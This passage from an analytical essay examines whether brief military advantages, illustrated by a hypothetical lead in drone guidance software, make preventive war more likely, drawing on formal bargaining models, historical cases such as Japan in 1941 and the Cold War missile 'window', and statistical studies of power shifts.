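Liu and Wen propose another way to keep the peace, in which the rising state waits until the danger has passed before raising the value of what the two states are disputing. In their model, a barrier holds that value down. Only the rising state can remove it, and a war would make it permanent, so the declining state would gain less by fighting. The barrier could be a missing pipeline, if the province has a gas field that is of little use without one and only B can build it. With A's chance of winning at 0.7 now and 0.5 later,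 and the other figures as before, B can prevent an attack by waiting to build if the province yields no more than about three quarters of its full value without the pipeline. B can build it once A's lead has gone, and if that lead lasts only two months, B would lose very little by waiting.

The paper is mainly about trade wars. Liu and Wen argue that trade barriers between the United States and China helped keep relations peaceful before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them made the 2018 trade war more likely. This is one case, and much else changed between the two countries in those 17 years, so the case shows only that the model is plausible.

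The declining state can also act to avoid a full war. In a 2021 model by Schram, which Liu and Wen describe, it starts low-level conflicts to slow its rival's rise. A could sabotage the computers B's programmers use. If this delayed B's software by two months, A would have less reason to attack before the software arrived. However, B might treat the sabotage as an act of war.

Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A race in drone software is also open-ended, because neither A nor B can ever stop paying for the next update, but its cost is small compared with that of a nuclear arsenal.

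### A rival that chooses to rise in secret

In the models so far, B grows stronger whatever anyone does. In reality, B's government decides whether to pay for new drones, and A may be able to influence that decision by threatening to attack.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each holds half the province. B could build a system that would permanently cut A's chance of winning to 0.3. With the same costs and discounting as before, half the province forever is worth 5 to A, and a war now is worth 4. If B builds the system and A does nothing, A keeps its half for one more year and then gets 0.2 a year, which is worth 2.3, so A would attack if it saw B building. B would also get only 4 from a war, so it would not build, and the peace would hold.

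This no longer works if A cannot see what B is doing, because B is then tempted to build and A has to guess whether it has started. With these figures, A does better to attack once it puts the chance that B is building above about 37 percent, so A can do better to attack even when B is probably not building.

In a 2014 bargaining model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, a rising state's decision to pursue a large shift in power can lead to war only if its rival cannot reliably observe that decision. If the rival can observe it, the threat of attack deters the build-up. Debs and Monteiro applied the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was aimed at weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

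In a 2012 model of the spread of new weapons, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that a state which already has a new weapon is more likely to go to war to keep it from a rival when the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and durable. Drone guidance software may well make a large shift likely, but the shift is usually not durable. In their later model of nuclear programmes, one state follows another's progress through imperfect intelligence, and is most tempted to attack when the programme seems close to success.

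Software is easier to hide than a nuclear programme, which makes mistakes like the one over Iraq more likely. But it also takes less time to finish. If B can write an update in three months and A's spies need four to learn of it, B's drones will have the update before A can launch a preventive attack. The danger is greatest when a warning comes early enough to act on but is too vague to be sure of. Rumours about a large new drone factory would fit this better than rumours about a software update.

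### When to use a capability that will not keep

A government may also have to decide when to use a weapon that could stop working at any time. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, study this problem for secret ways into a rival's computers, which usually depend on a flaw the rival has not noticed. The rival may happen to find the flaw and fix it, and is more likely to do so after an attack.

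The owner knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake next year. It chooses a threshold and uses the capability whenever the stakes reach it. A low threshold wastes the capability on something minor, and a high one risks losing it before anything important happens. Axelrod and Iliev calculate the value V of the capability as

V = Q·G / [(1 − wP) + Q·w(P − S)].

Q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the discount factor. P, or persistence, is the chance that the capability survives a period in which its owner does not use it. S, or stealth, is the chance that it survives being used. In each period, the owner either uses the capability, gains G and keeps it with probability S, or waits and keeps it with probability P. Adding up these two possibilities gives the formula.

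Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, the discount factor is 0.9, and a military capability can be used only once. If the capability lasts until it is used, its owner should wait for a 5 or a 6, which gives it an expected value of 4.58. Waiting for a 6 takes too long and lowers that value to 4.00, while using the capability on the first roll lowers it to 3.50.

If the capability has only a 0.3 probability of surviving an unused year, the owner should use it at once, whatever the roll. This policy has an expected value of 3.50, slightly more than the 3.49 from waiting for a roll of 2 or higher. Even after a roll of 1, using the capability yields 1, while keeping it yields a 0.3 chance of having something worth 3.50 next year, which is worth about 0.95 today.

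The owner of a short-lived capability should sometimes still wait to use it because, as Axelrod and Iliev note, the most important events in international politics matter far more than typical ones. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the same fast-decaying capability should wait when the roll is worth 1 or 2. An owner whose capability never decays should wait for the 32.

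Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence. It makes a state more willing to use a capability on small occasions, because the state will probably still have it afterwards. Attack drones have little stealth in this sense because they leave wreckage behind, so A might keep its best software off its drones during minor border clashes and save it for a major battle.

Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with several real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, relied on four undiscovered flaws. Its designers could not expect all four to last, but they hid the worm so well that it escaped detection for 17 months. Under the model, early use is best in such a case, and the attackers did use it early. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, does not fit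 the model. China could have kept this leverage for years, but it lost much of it by using it once, because other countries then invested in their own production.

These comparisons are weak evidence about how governments behave, so the model is more useful as advice than as a prediction. Axelrod and Iliev estimate the stakes and expected lifetimes after the fact, and when China's choice does not match the model, they conclude that China made a mistake.

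Cyber weapons also vary widely in how long they last. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that attacks through undiscovered flaws go on for 312 days on average. They also report that researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two popular browsers within three years. A weapon's lifespan largely depends on the kind of flaw, how the attacker gets in and how carefully the target maintains its systems. About 30 percent of published flaws remain unpatched a month after publication. A state that can afford to keep finding new flaws loses little when a rival fixes one, so it is under less pressure to use them than a poorer state with a single good weapon.

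Experts have disagreed about how a cyber weapon's short life affects the timing of its use. Martin Libicki argued in 2007 that a cyber weapon, like surprise, is best saved for when its owner needs it most. Andrew Krepinevich warned in 2012 of pressure to use such weapons before they stop working. Either view can be right, depending on how fast the weapon decays and how much the stakes vary.

### Using a tool and starting a war

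The die-roll example leaves out too much to serve as advice to start a war. The owner of a cyber weapon in this model risks only the weapon, while A would risk its army and perhaps its capital. The model's target does not bargain or hit back, and Axelrod and Iliev leave a contest between two armed sides to later research. B, however, can respond to A's lead by offering a larger share of the province or by fighting on until the lead has gone. A cyber weapon may also achieve its purpose alone, whereas A needs much more than better guidance software to win a war.

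Much of this difference disappears once a war has begun. An army already at war suffers losses and expense whether or not it uses its new drones, so it has good reason to use its lead before it fades, unless a more important battle is coming. Brief leads should therefore affect when armies launch offensives more than whether wars begin.

The two decisions are hardest to separate in a crisis. A's generals might propose a single raid on B's drone depots while the new software still works, and describe the raid as the use of a tool. B would then have to decide whether to treat it as the start of a war.

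## Historical cases of leaders who attacked and leaders who waited

A model can show that a state would gain by attacking during a brief lead, but we can learn whether leaders reason this way only from records of real decisions. Minutes of secret meetings, war plans and budgets survive from several governments that thought their lead was about to end, including some that attacked and some that waited.

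### How Van Evera tests his theory

Van Evera chose three well-documented cases: Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. He made four predictions about them. First, governments that see a large window should attack early, take risks, distrust agreements and rush diplomacy more than other governments do. Second, the same government should do these things more when its window is larger. Third, its leaders should cite the coming power shift as their reason. Fourth, officials who think the window is large should press harder for such policies than colleagues who think it is small.

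A successful prediction is weak evidence for a theory if other theories predict the same thing. Greed, nationalism or overconfidence could each explain an attack. Van Evera therefore gives most weight to behaviour that he thinks other theories cannot easily explain, such as a government's refusal to spend a few days studying whether it can win.

### Japan, 1940–41

Japan in 1941 is the closest historical match to a brief military lead. It secretly began a large naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until the fall of France in 1940. Because warships take years to build, Japan had the stronger fleet in the Pacific in 1941–42. But its leaders knew new American ships would end this lead between 1942 and 1944.

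Japanese planners thought they had a chance of victory if their navy was at least half the size of the whole American navy. They considered half enough because the United States had to keep many ships in the Atlantic and Japan would be defending against an American advance across the Pacific. They expected the ratio to be 7:10 in late 1941, 5:10 in 1943 and 3:10 in 1944.

Events elsewhere made the moment look even better for a Japanese attack. Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands, leaving their colonies in South-East Asia unprotected, and Britain was busy fighting Germany. In the spring of 1941 the United States moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, which made a Soviet attack on Japan less likely.

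In July the United States imposed an oil embargo on Japan. Japan had enough oil for two years at most, and its navy was burning 400 tons an hour. Planners also wanted to move south in winter, when the Soviet Union could not easily attack Japan from the north. These pressures shortened Japan's window to act from about two years to only months.

Japan's top policy group, the Liaison Conference, set a deadline of 10 October for deciding on war but missed it. On 15 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, still thought a compromise with the United States was possible, but General Hideki Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange. Tojo soon replaced him. On 23 October the army chief of staff, Gen Sugiyama, rejected further analysis, saying, "We can't devote four or five days to study." A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within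 two days.

According to Van Evera, the Liaison Conference never seriously discussed whether Japan could win a war against the United States and Britain. The navy did not tell the conference about its plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so most of the government had no chance to criticise it.

Officials disagreed about whether war was coming anyway. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy chief of staff, thought there was about a 50 percent chance that the United States would attack later if Japan did not move first, and the army's vice-chief of staff thought war was unavoidable. The finance and foreign ministers thought war was avoidable, so they opposed an attack. This split fits Levy's view that the motive for preventive war depends on how likely leaders think a later war is.

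Van Evera considers several rival explanations for Japan's attack. Japan's leaders were fierce nationalists, saw an advantage in striking first and underestimated the American will to fight. He thinks these causes were too weak on their own to make Japan attack a country with ten times its industrial capacity. They also do not explain the hurry. Fear of an imminent American first strike could explain it, but Japan's leaders did not expect one. Van Evera adds that a delay until the spring of 1942 might have prevented the war, because Japan was counting on a German victory, which by then looked doubtful.

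The embargo probably mattered more to the timing than the naval lead. Japanese leaders had known about the American shipbuilding programme for a year, but set a deadline for war within weeks of losing their oil supply. They also had no hope of outbuilding the United States later, unlike a state that expects to regain its lead with its next software update.

Japan attacked on 7 December, about three months after the Liaison Conference first set a deadline. Van Evera describes its government as being in a "blind rush", but it took about as long to decide and act as A's lead would last.

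### Germany and the order of Hitler's wars

Nazi Germany allows a direct comparison between windows of opportunity and ideology as explanations for war. Hitler wanted to conquer land in the Soviet Union and hoped for a partnership with Britain. If he had followed only these aims, he would have turned east first and left Britain alone. Instead he made a pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and fought France and Britain before invading the Soviet Union.

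Van Evera attributes this order to changes in military strength. In 1933 Britain and France together spent twice as much on defence as Germany. Germany overtook them in 1935 and by 1937–38 was spending about twice as much as both combined. However, Britain and France together had about one and a half times Germany's share of world manufacturing, so they could expect to regain the lead once their economies had fully switched to war production.

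In November 1939 Hitler told his generals that the moment was favourable and might not be in six months. He also argued that he could not safely turn east until he had defeated France. By 1941 he saw an opportunity in the east too, because Stalin had killed about half of the Soviet officer corps in the purges of 1937–38 and the army had not recovered.

The windows explain the order and timing of Hitler's wars better than they explain why he wanted war. Van Evera accepts that ideology rather than windows explains the murder of Europe's Jews, and that both explanations fit the invasion of the Soviet Union. A German government without Hitler's aims might have seen the same spending figures and stayed at peace.

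Britain and France had a window of opportunity to attack Germany in 1933–35 and did not use it. Van Evera does not count this heavily against his theory, because both governments badly underestimated how aggressive Germany was, and Britain also underestimated how fast Germany was arming. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose argument Levy summarises, holds that British leaders showed restraint when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 partly because they feared that a preventive war would not make Britain safe and would leave an unstable peace that people considered illegitimate.

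### American restraint in 1945–54

Some American leaders began to think about preventive war almost as soon as they had the atomic bomb. This meant attacking an enemy that seemed about to become able to bomb the United States. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread, but leaders often advocated it cryptically because it conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, openly favoured a war for peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks.

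That year American officials thought their country was militarily weak. General Omar Bradley said the United States might be in danger of losing if a world war broke out in November. Defence spending then rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, or from 4.6 to 12.8 percent of gross national product. By 1953 officials believed the country was well ahead of the Soviet Union but would not stay ahead.

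Van Evera's third test uses the work of the diplomatic historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that policy changed with these beliefs. From 1952, American plans included sending troops to reopen the roads to West Berlin if the Soviet Union closed them, and fighting a general war for the city. The plans of 1950–51 had included neither. The military opposed fighting China over Indochina in 1950, but in 1952 it planned to attack Chinese territory if China intervened there. Soviet policy became more cautious over the same period.

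Trachtenberg also found that government insiders, who were gloomy about the balance in 1950, advised caution until the build-up had taken effect, while commentators outside the government thought the country was already strong and called for tougher policies sooner. This difference supports Van Evera's fourth prediction and is hard to explain by a general change in the national mood.

In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose, but they did not start one. Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction of the theory that fading advantages make war more likely. He explains the failure partly by the moderate size of the US window of opportunity. A war was expected to do enormous damage, and Eisenhower once said that winning a global war would be even worse than losing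 one. Soviet policy had also softened after Stalin's death earlier that year, and allies would have disapproved of an attack.

### Lebow's case against the window argument

In *Windows of Opportunity*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (1984) asked whether states really do attack when they have a temporary military advantage. Many people in Washington had warned that the Soviet Union might attack or coerce the United States once Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. Lebow objected that they were treating relative military advantage as the decisive consideration in choosing war.

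In three case histories, leaders assumed that their rival was aggressive and would keep arming. Two of them are Germany's rivalry with Russia from 1905 to 1914 and the American rivalry with the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. Germany was stronger than Russia for years without attacking, and the United States never used its nuclear advantage to start a war.

Lebow gives two reasons for such restraint. First, leaders care about the absolute losses from a war as well as who would come out ahead. A war that killed ten million of the enemy's people and two million of their own would be a relative success but still a catastrophe. Second, leaders are unwilling to take personal responsibility for starting a war. He suggests that absolute losses matter more as they grow, so calculations of relative advantage may be a poor guide to decisions about nuclear weapons.

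His reasoning is less reassuring about drones. A government that orders a raid putting few soldiers at risk may expect to lose little, even if it loses much more in the war that follows.

Levy describes a related political reason for restraint. Leaders who start a war bear the political consequences themselves, but those who wait can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. With a lead that lasts three months, however, those consequences would probably arrive while the same leaders were still in office. Levy also cites the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who doubted that the American public would support bold military action merely because a rival had suddenly become more capable.

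Levy points out that Lebow's comparison mainly tests whether states attack when the military balance favours them, not whether they attack because they fear decline. Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan, but it went to war in 1914, when its leaders feared the completion of Russia's arms programme. Lebow's cases are therefore good evidence that a better weapon does not by itself lead its owner to attack, but weaker evidence about how a government acts when it expects its rival to overtake it.

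### The missile window that was not there

By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 nuclear warheads on land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union had caught up and was adding about 500 a year. Americans often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy 90 percent of the American missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. Supporters of new American missiles said the country would face a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s until those missiles were ready later in the decade. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that these supporters feared bolder Soviet behaviour around the world even if no attack came.

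The danger was doubtful even by the American figures. The forces surviving such a strike, mainly submarines and bombers, could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. A Soviet leader would also have had to trust hundreds of warheads to work as planned in an attack nobody had ever tried.

The figures were also wrong. American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but could not be sure how accurate they were. In 1976 a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, argued that official estimates of the missiles' accuracy were too low, and later estimates were higher. When the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in 1977, American analysts apparently mistook them for a more advanced generation they had not expected until the 1980s.

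They estimated that half of the warheads would land within 220–280 metres of their targets. Soviet records that Podvig examined give about 350–400 metres. The difference matters a great deal against a small, hardened target. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 250 metres and its misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. If half of all warheads land within 250 metres, two warheads have a 75 percent chance of destroying a silo. If half land within 375 metres, the chance is only about 46 percent. In an attack on 1,000 silos with two warheads aimed at each, about 250 silos would survive in the first case and 540 in the second.

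Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. He concludes that it could not have carried out a successful first strike and that Soviet planners concentrated on retaliation. A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the "window of vulnerability" thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority supported it.

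The scare over American missile silos lost much of its force in April 1983, when a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general, assessed American forces as a whole. It found that the Soviet Union could not destroy both the silos and the bomber bases without giving one of them warning. The commission recommended putting 100 new MX missiles into existing silos, although fear for those silos had been the main argument for building a missile that could survive elsewhere. By then, the imagined window of vulnerability had led the United States to begin a large military build-up rather than go to war.

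American analysts misjudged the Soviet missiles even though they could observe test flights with radars and satellites. A would have even less evidence for judging B's guidance software.

### Dreadnoughts and the Czech arms deal

A new weapon made the balance less certain in the naval race before the First World War. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, was faster and had more heavy guns than any earlier battleship. But it made Britain's large fleet of older battleships less valuable, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Germany did not complete a similar ship until 1909.

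Britain did not attack during those three years. Its naval chief, Admiral John Fisher, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour, much as Britain had attacked Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet in 1807. The king rejected the idea, but German leaders still feared such an attack. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval programme, expected his fleet to pass through a "danger zone" in which it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to fight it.

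By 1909 the British were worried too. Many politicians and journalists believed that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding and might soon draw level. Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts, twice the number proposed by ministers who wanted to save money. It could protect its lead by building more ships instead of fighting.

The German army and navy disagreed about when to fight. In December 1912 the army chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, thought war was unavoidable and, in words that Levy quotes, "the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait 18 months, until workers had finished widening the Kiel Canal for the new battleships. Moltke was thinking mainly of the Russian and French armies, and Tirpitz of the British navy. A government that leads in one kind of weapon may be behind in another, and its commanders may likewise disagree about whether waiting would help.

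The other case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-made arms from Czechoslovakia, and Israel attacked 13 months later. Levy finds that the deal gave Israeli leaders a stronger motive for preventive war because they thought another war was inevitable and had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States. Egypt's soldiers needed time to learn to use the new weapons, so the first shipment did not immediately make Egypt more dangerous.

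France began supplying Israel with jets and tanks in 1956, but Israel still attacked Egypt. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal in July, and Britain and France were ready to fight alongside Israel. This rare opportunity might have passed even if Egypt had bought no more weapons, which gave Israel another reason to hurry. Levy considers it misleading to call the war simply preventive, because other causes may have been just as necessary.

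The three governments planned the attack so secretly that they excluded their own top diplomats, and they underestimated how strongly the United States would object. Under American pressure, Israel gave up the land it had taken. Egypt later rebuilt its forces with Soviet help, but it did not fight another major war with Israel until 1967.

Van Evera thinks that the window was too small to reward an attack by France in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and Israel in 1956. He counts Japan's war against Russia in 1904 and Israel's against its neighbours in 1967 among the successes. The failures matter for the argument about brief leads because a mistaken belief that the window is large can be enough to prompt an attack.

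### How much weight the cases can bear

Wars are easier to identify than decisions not to start one. Van Evera suggests that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses would not have begun without a window, or the belief in one. But the risk depends on how many windows there were altogether, and nobody has a reliable count. Windows would be extremely dangerous if ten out of 20 led to war, but much less so if ten out of 1,000 did. Van Evera also chose cases in which leaders saw large changes in power, so these cases cannot show how leaders usually react to small ones.

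Leaders' own explanations can also mislead, because "now or never" is a useful argument for winning over doubters. Hitler made this argument in August 1939 to generals, some of whom had plotted against him a year earlier to prevent a war. Levy warns that a government may start a purely aggressive war and then justify it as prevention.

Some governments have reason to hide a preventive motive. In 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, insisted that Russia must mobilise first, partly because he believed Germany's Social Democrats would approve money only for a defensive war. Minutes of secret meetings, like those from Japan in 1941, are better evidence of motive than speeches, although officials also exaggerate in private to get their way.

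Most of the windows in these cases lasted for years. Japan expected its naval advantage to last about two years, German leaders in 1914 thought they had about three, and Americans in the late 1970s feared they would be vulnerable for about five. A government with a three-month lead would have far less time to compare forecasts, look for allies and build more weapons.

A few windows lasted only weeks or months, but they opened between states that were already fighting or close to it. British and French troops clashed in the Ohio Valley in 1754. The two governments were close to settling the dispute in 1755 when France sent reinforcements across the Atlantic in warships stripped of most of their guns. Britain attacked the fleet while it was nearly defenceless but captured only two ships. Even so, according to Van Evera, the attack helped end the talks before diplomats could correct the false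 intelligence behind much of the dispute.

In October 1950, after American troops had entered North Korea, China decided to join the war. It first planned to build up its forces and attack after about six months. The Americans advanced so quickly that they threatened to overrun the positions China meant to use and left their own troops strung out along mountain roads. China cut its timetable to six weeks and attacked on 26 November.

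## Statistical studies of power shifts and preventive attack

### Counting wars that began with an early attack

In *Exploding the Powderkeg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars fought since 1815 and found three that were preemptive: the First World War, the war between China and the United States in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. He concluded that such wars "almost never happen" and that the motive to preempt was not enough by itself to cause even these three.

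Van Evera replied that something that causes three major wars in 180 years happens more often than "almost never". He also thought Reiter's standard was too strict, because hardly any war has a single cause.

Their dispute is partly about definitions. Reiter leaves out attacks on neutral countries by states already at war, such as Germany's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940, while Van Evera includes them. Van Evera leaves out China's attack in 1950, which he considers opportunistic. Both count the First World War, Reiter because of Germany's mobilisation and Van Evera because of Russia's mobilisation and Germany's attack on Belgium. Reiter counts so few wars that reclassifying one changes his total by a third.

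Reiter's count of preemptive wars tests window theory only indirectly, because it leaves out preventive attacks. If a state attacked because its rival would have jam-proof drones in three months, Reiter would not count the war, since the rival was not about to strike. Preemptive wars could therefore be very rare even if windows had caused dozens of wars.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than 1,000 battle casualties. He used existing databases to identify which side attacked and which side wanted to change the status quo. He classed a war as preemptive or preventive, without separating the two, when a state content with the status quo attacked one that was not. Fifteen wars (19 percent) fit this rule, and including 11 ambiguous cases would raise the share to 33 percent.

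Lindley reached his best estimate, 29 percent, by comparing the strength of the attackers. In the 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70 percent for states that attacked to overturn the status quo. Attackers in the 11 ambiguous wars were weak enough on average to suggest that about eight of those wars belonged with the clear cases.

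The rule is crude, as Lindley acknowledges. It classifies the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive, which many analysts would dispute. It also ignores whether the attacker was declining. If state A wanted to move the border and state B did not, an attack by A would count as an attempt to change the status quo, even if A attacked when it did because its lead was ending. The comparison of strength has a similar weakness, since window theory predicts that a declining state will attack while it is still strong. The 29 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many wars windows have caused.

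### Comparing years of war with years of peace

A list of wars leaves out temporary advantages that passed without war, so researchers usually build a table with one row for every pair of countries in every year, whether or not they fought. *Commitment Problems*, a teaching text, sets up a test of this kind that compares future changes in the balance of power between two countries with the likelihood of a militarised dispute between them.

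Lemke (2003) conducted the first general statistical test of the preventive motive in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*. He defined the motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. It finds that war was more likely when governments paid higher interest on their debt, even though expensive credit makes a war harder to pay for. A plausible explanation is that a rising state which cannot borrow cheaply has less to offer a declining one in return for peace.

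The paper's theoretical model also implies that power shifts are most dangerous when they are improbable but extreme, though the evidence on interest rates does not test this. If that is right, A has more reason to attack over a small chance of a breakthrough by B that would leave A helpless than over B's next routine update, which will almost certainly arrive and change little.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, disagree with Lemke. They argue that a test should measure what leaders expect, for which observed power is a poor substitute. They built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used it to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war. When that chance rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But war between any two states is so rare that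 even a doubled risk would usually be small.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ mainly in how they measure expectations. Levy criticises Lemke's study for relying on a single index of overall power, because governments fear different kinds of strength. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about the German air force. Lemke may have found no consistent effect because the motive rarely matters, or because the index measures it badly. Bell and Johnson's forecasts are closer to what the theory requires, but leaders may not have expected what a statistical model would have predicted. For example, American officials overestimated Soviet missiles for years.

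Researchers could instead use the power shifts that actually followed, but war changes those too. If A attacks in March and destroys B's factories, the records for the next year will not show the rise in B's power that A feared.

Whether a study records who attacked also matters. *Commitment Problems* uses pairs of states without recording which one attacked, so an attack by the rising state counts as much as one by the declining state. Bell and Johnson look at which side started the war, which is a better test, but researchers often disagree about who started a war. Under the strict rules of one of the two standard databases, Poland started the Second World War, and Lindley found that the two databases listed different initiators in 22 of his 79 wars.

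Selection bias is harder to correct. Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* that the threat of attack deters large build-ups that a rival can see. If so, the build-ups that do take place are mostly ones that rivals tolerated or missed. Suppose 100 states consider a build-up and 20 of them would be attacked for it. If 18 of those 20 foresee the attack and hold back, the data will contain 82 build-ups and two attacks, a rate of 2.4 percent instead of the 20 percent that would result if all 100 went ahead.

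Kim and Morrow offer a more reassuring explanation for a weak statistical effect. In their account, states can see a shift coming, so they grant the rising state's demands as it grows, and grievances do not build up into a major war. In a table of wars, such a shift would look the same as one nobody noticed. A finding of no effect could therefore mean that fear prevented the most dangerous build-ups, that diplomacy dealt with them, or that the motive for preventive attack was weak from the start.

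### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes make it easier to identify what a declining state fears. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. The cases can therefore help reveal the motive for an attack even when leaders decided against it.

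Such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic and when the two had different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, and Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. In a logistic model, this coefficient would multiply the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.4 to over 120, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

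Attacks on nuclear programs have been rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. His count predates the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Many of the earlier attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. Only a handful happened outside a war, including Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

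Governments have also considered attacks and decided against them. The United States discussed striking Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack a Pakistani enrichment plant, but India called off the raid at the last minute.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. But Fuhrmann writes that the expected military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. Counting attacks that governments only considered could hide part of this deterrent effect, because a government that plans an attack and then drops it because of the likely consequences still counts as having considered one.

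Past fighting between two countries probably matters for drones too, since a government has more reason to fear a new weapon in the hands of an old enemy. The frequency of attacks on nuclear programmes may not apply to drones, because guidance software loses its value sooner than a nuclear weapon and, unlike the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes, does not depend on a single site.

### Do states with armed drones start more disputes?

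Hung's master's thesis at Duke University, *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (2024), tests whether armed drones change how often small states become involved in conflict. The data cover pairs of countries in each year from 2000 to 2020 and combine two databases of crises and armed conflicts. Hung defines small states mainly by military size and compares those with armed drones to those without, using a linear regression that controls for type of government, economic output, national capability and alliances.

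Hung found no direct link between having drones and more or less conflict. Hung suggests that drones might protect a small state by increasing an attacker's likely losses, or might encourage it to start conflicts it would once have avoided. If both happen, the effects could cancel out on average. Hung did find a statistically significant link between drones and alliances, and infers from it an indirect effect on conflict. That inference is weak, because a state may have allies and drones for the same reason, such as a dangerous neighbour.

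The same problem makes it hard to tell whether drones cause disputes. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats were one of several reasons states obtained them. A threatened state may buy drones one year and fight the next, even if the drones did not make the fight more likely. It would be better to compare that state with one that faced a similar threat but could not get drones.

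Existing data on drones reveal little about brief leads. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records transfers of military drones between countries from 1995 to September 2023, so it does not show when a country builds its own drones or updates the ones it has. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research also reports in *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) that states have not been open about how they use armed drones.

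None of these studies isolates the effect of autonomy. Hung measures whether a state has armed drones, so a drone that can find its own target counts the same as one that needs a pilot throughout its flight. So there is no statistical estimate of whether autonomy, or a two-month lead in it, makes states more likely to attack.

### What yearly data can miss

Many statistical studies of war measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. These are reasonable measures of a country's ability to fight a long industrial war, but they contain almost no information about software.

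Suppose A and B have equal scores on all six measures and each spends $20 billion a year on its armed forces. A then spends another $200 million on guidance modules. This raises its military spending by 1 percent but its overall score by only about a sixth of that, because spending is one of six measures. A's share of the two countries' combined power goes from 50 percent to about 50.04 percent. If the modules raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, as in the earlier example, the index will show almost none of the change.

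Levy points out that the standard indicators also miss sudden shifts that arguably helped cause attacks, such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway and Egypt's arms deal with Czechoslovakia. Both of these shifts took much longer than a software update does.

Even with better measures of technology, researchers could miss short leads if they recorded data only once a year. A two-month lead that begins in March would not appear in a December measurement. If the lead changes hands every three months, A and B will each hold it for half the year, and their yearly averages will look like those of two evenly matched states that have no reason to hurry. Yearly data can also hide the order of events. If B's update and A's attack happen in the same year, the data do not show which came first.

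### The data a proper test would need

A useful data set would have a row for each pair of rivals in each week or month. For each side, it would record when trained units received a new autonomous function, how many units had it, how well it worked against the rival's defences and when the rival copied or countered it. It would also have to include leads that ended without an attack.

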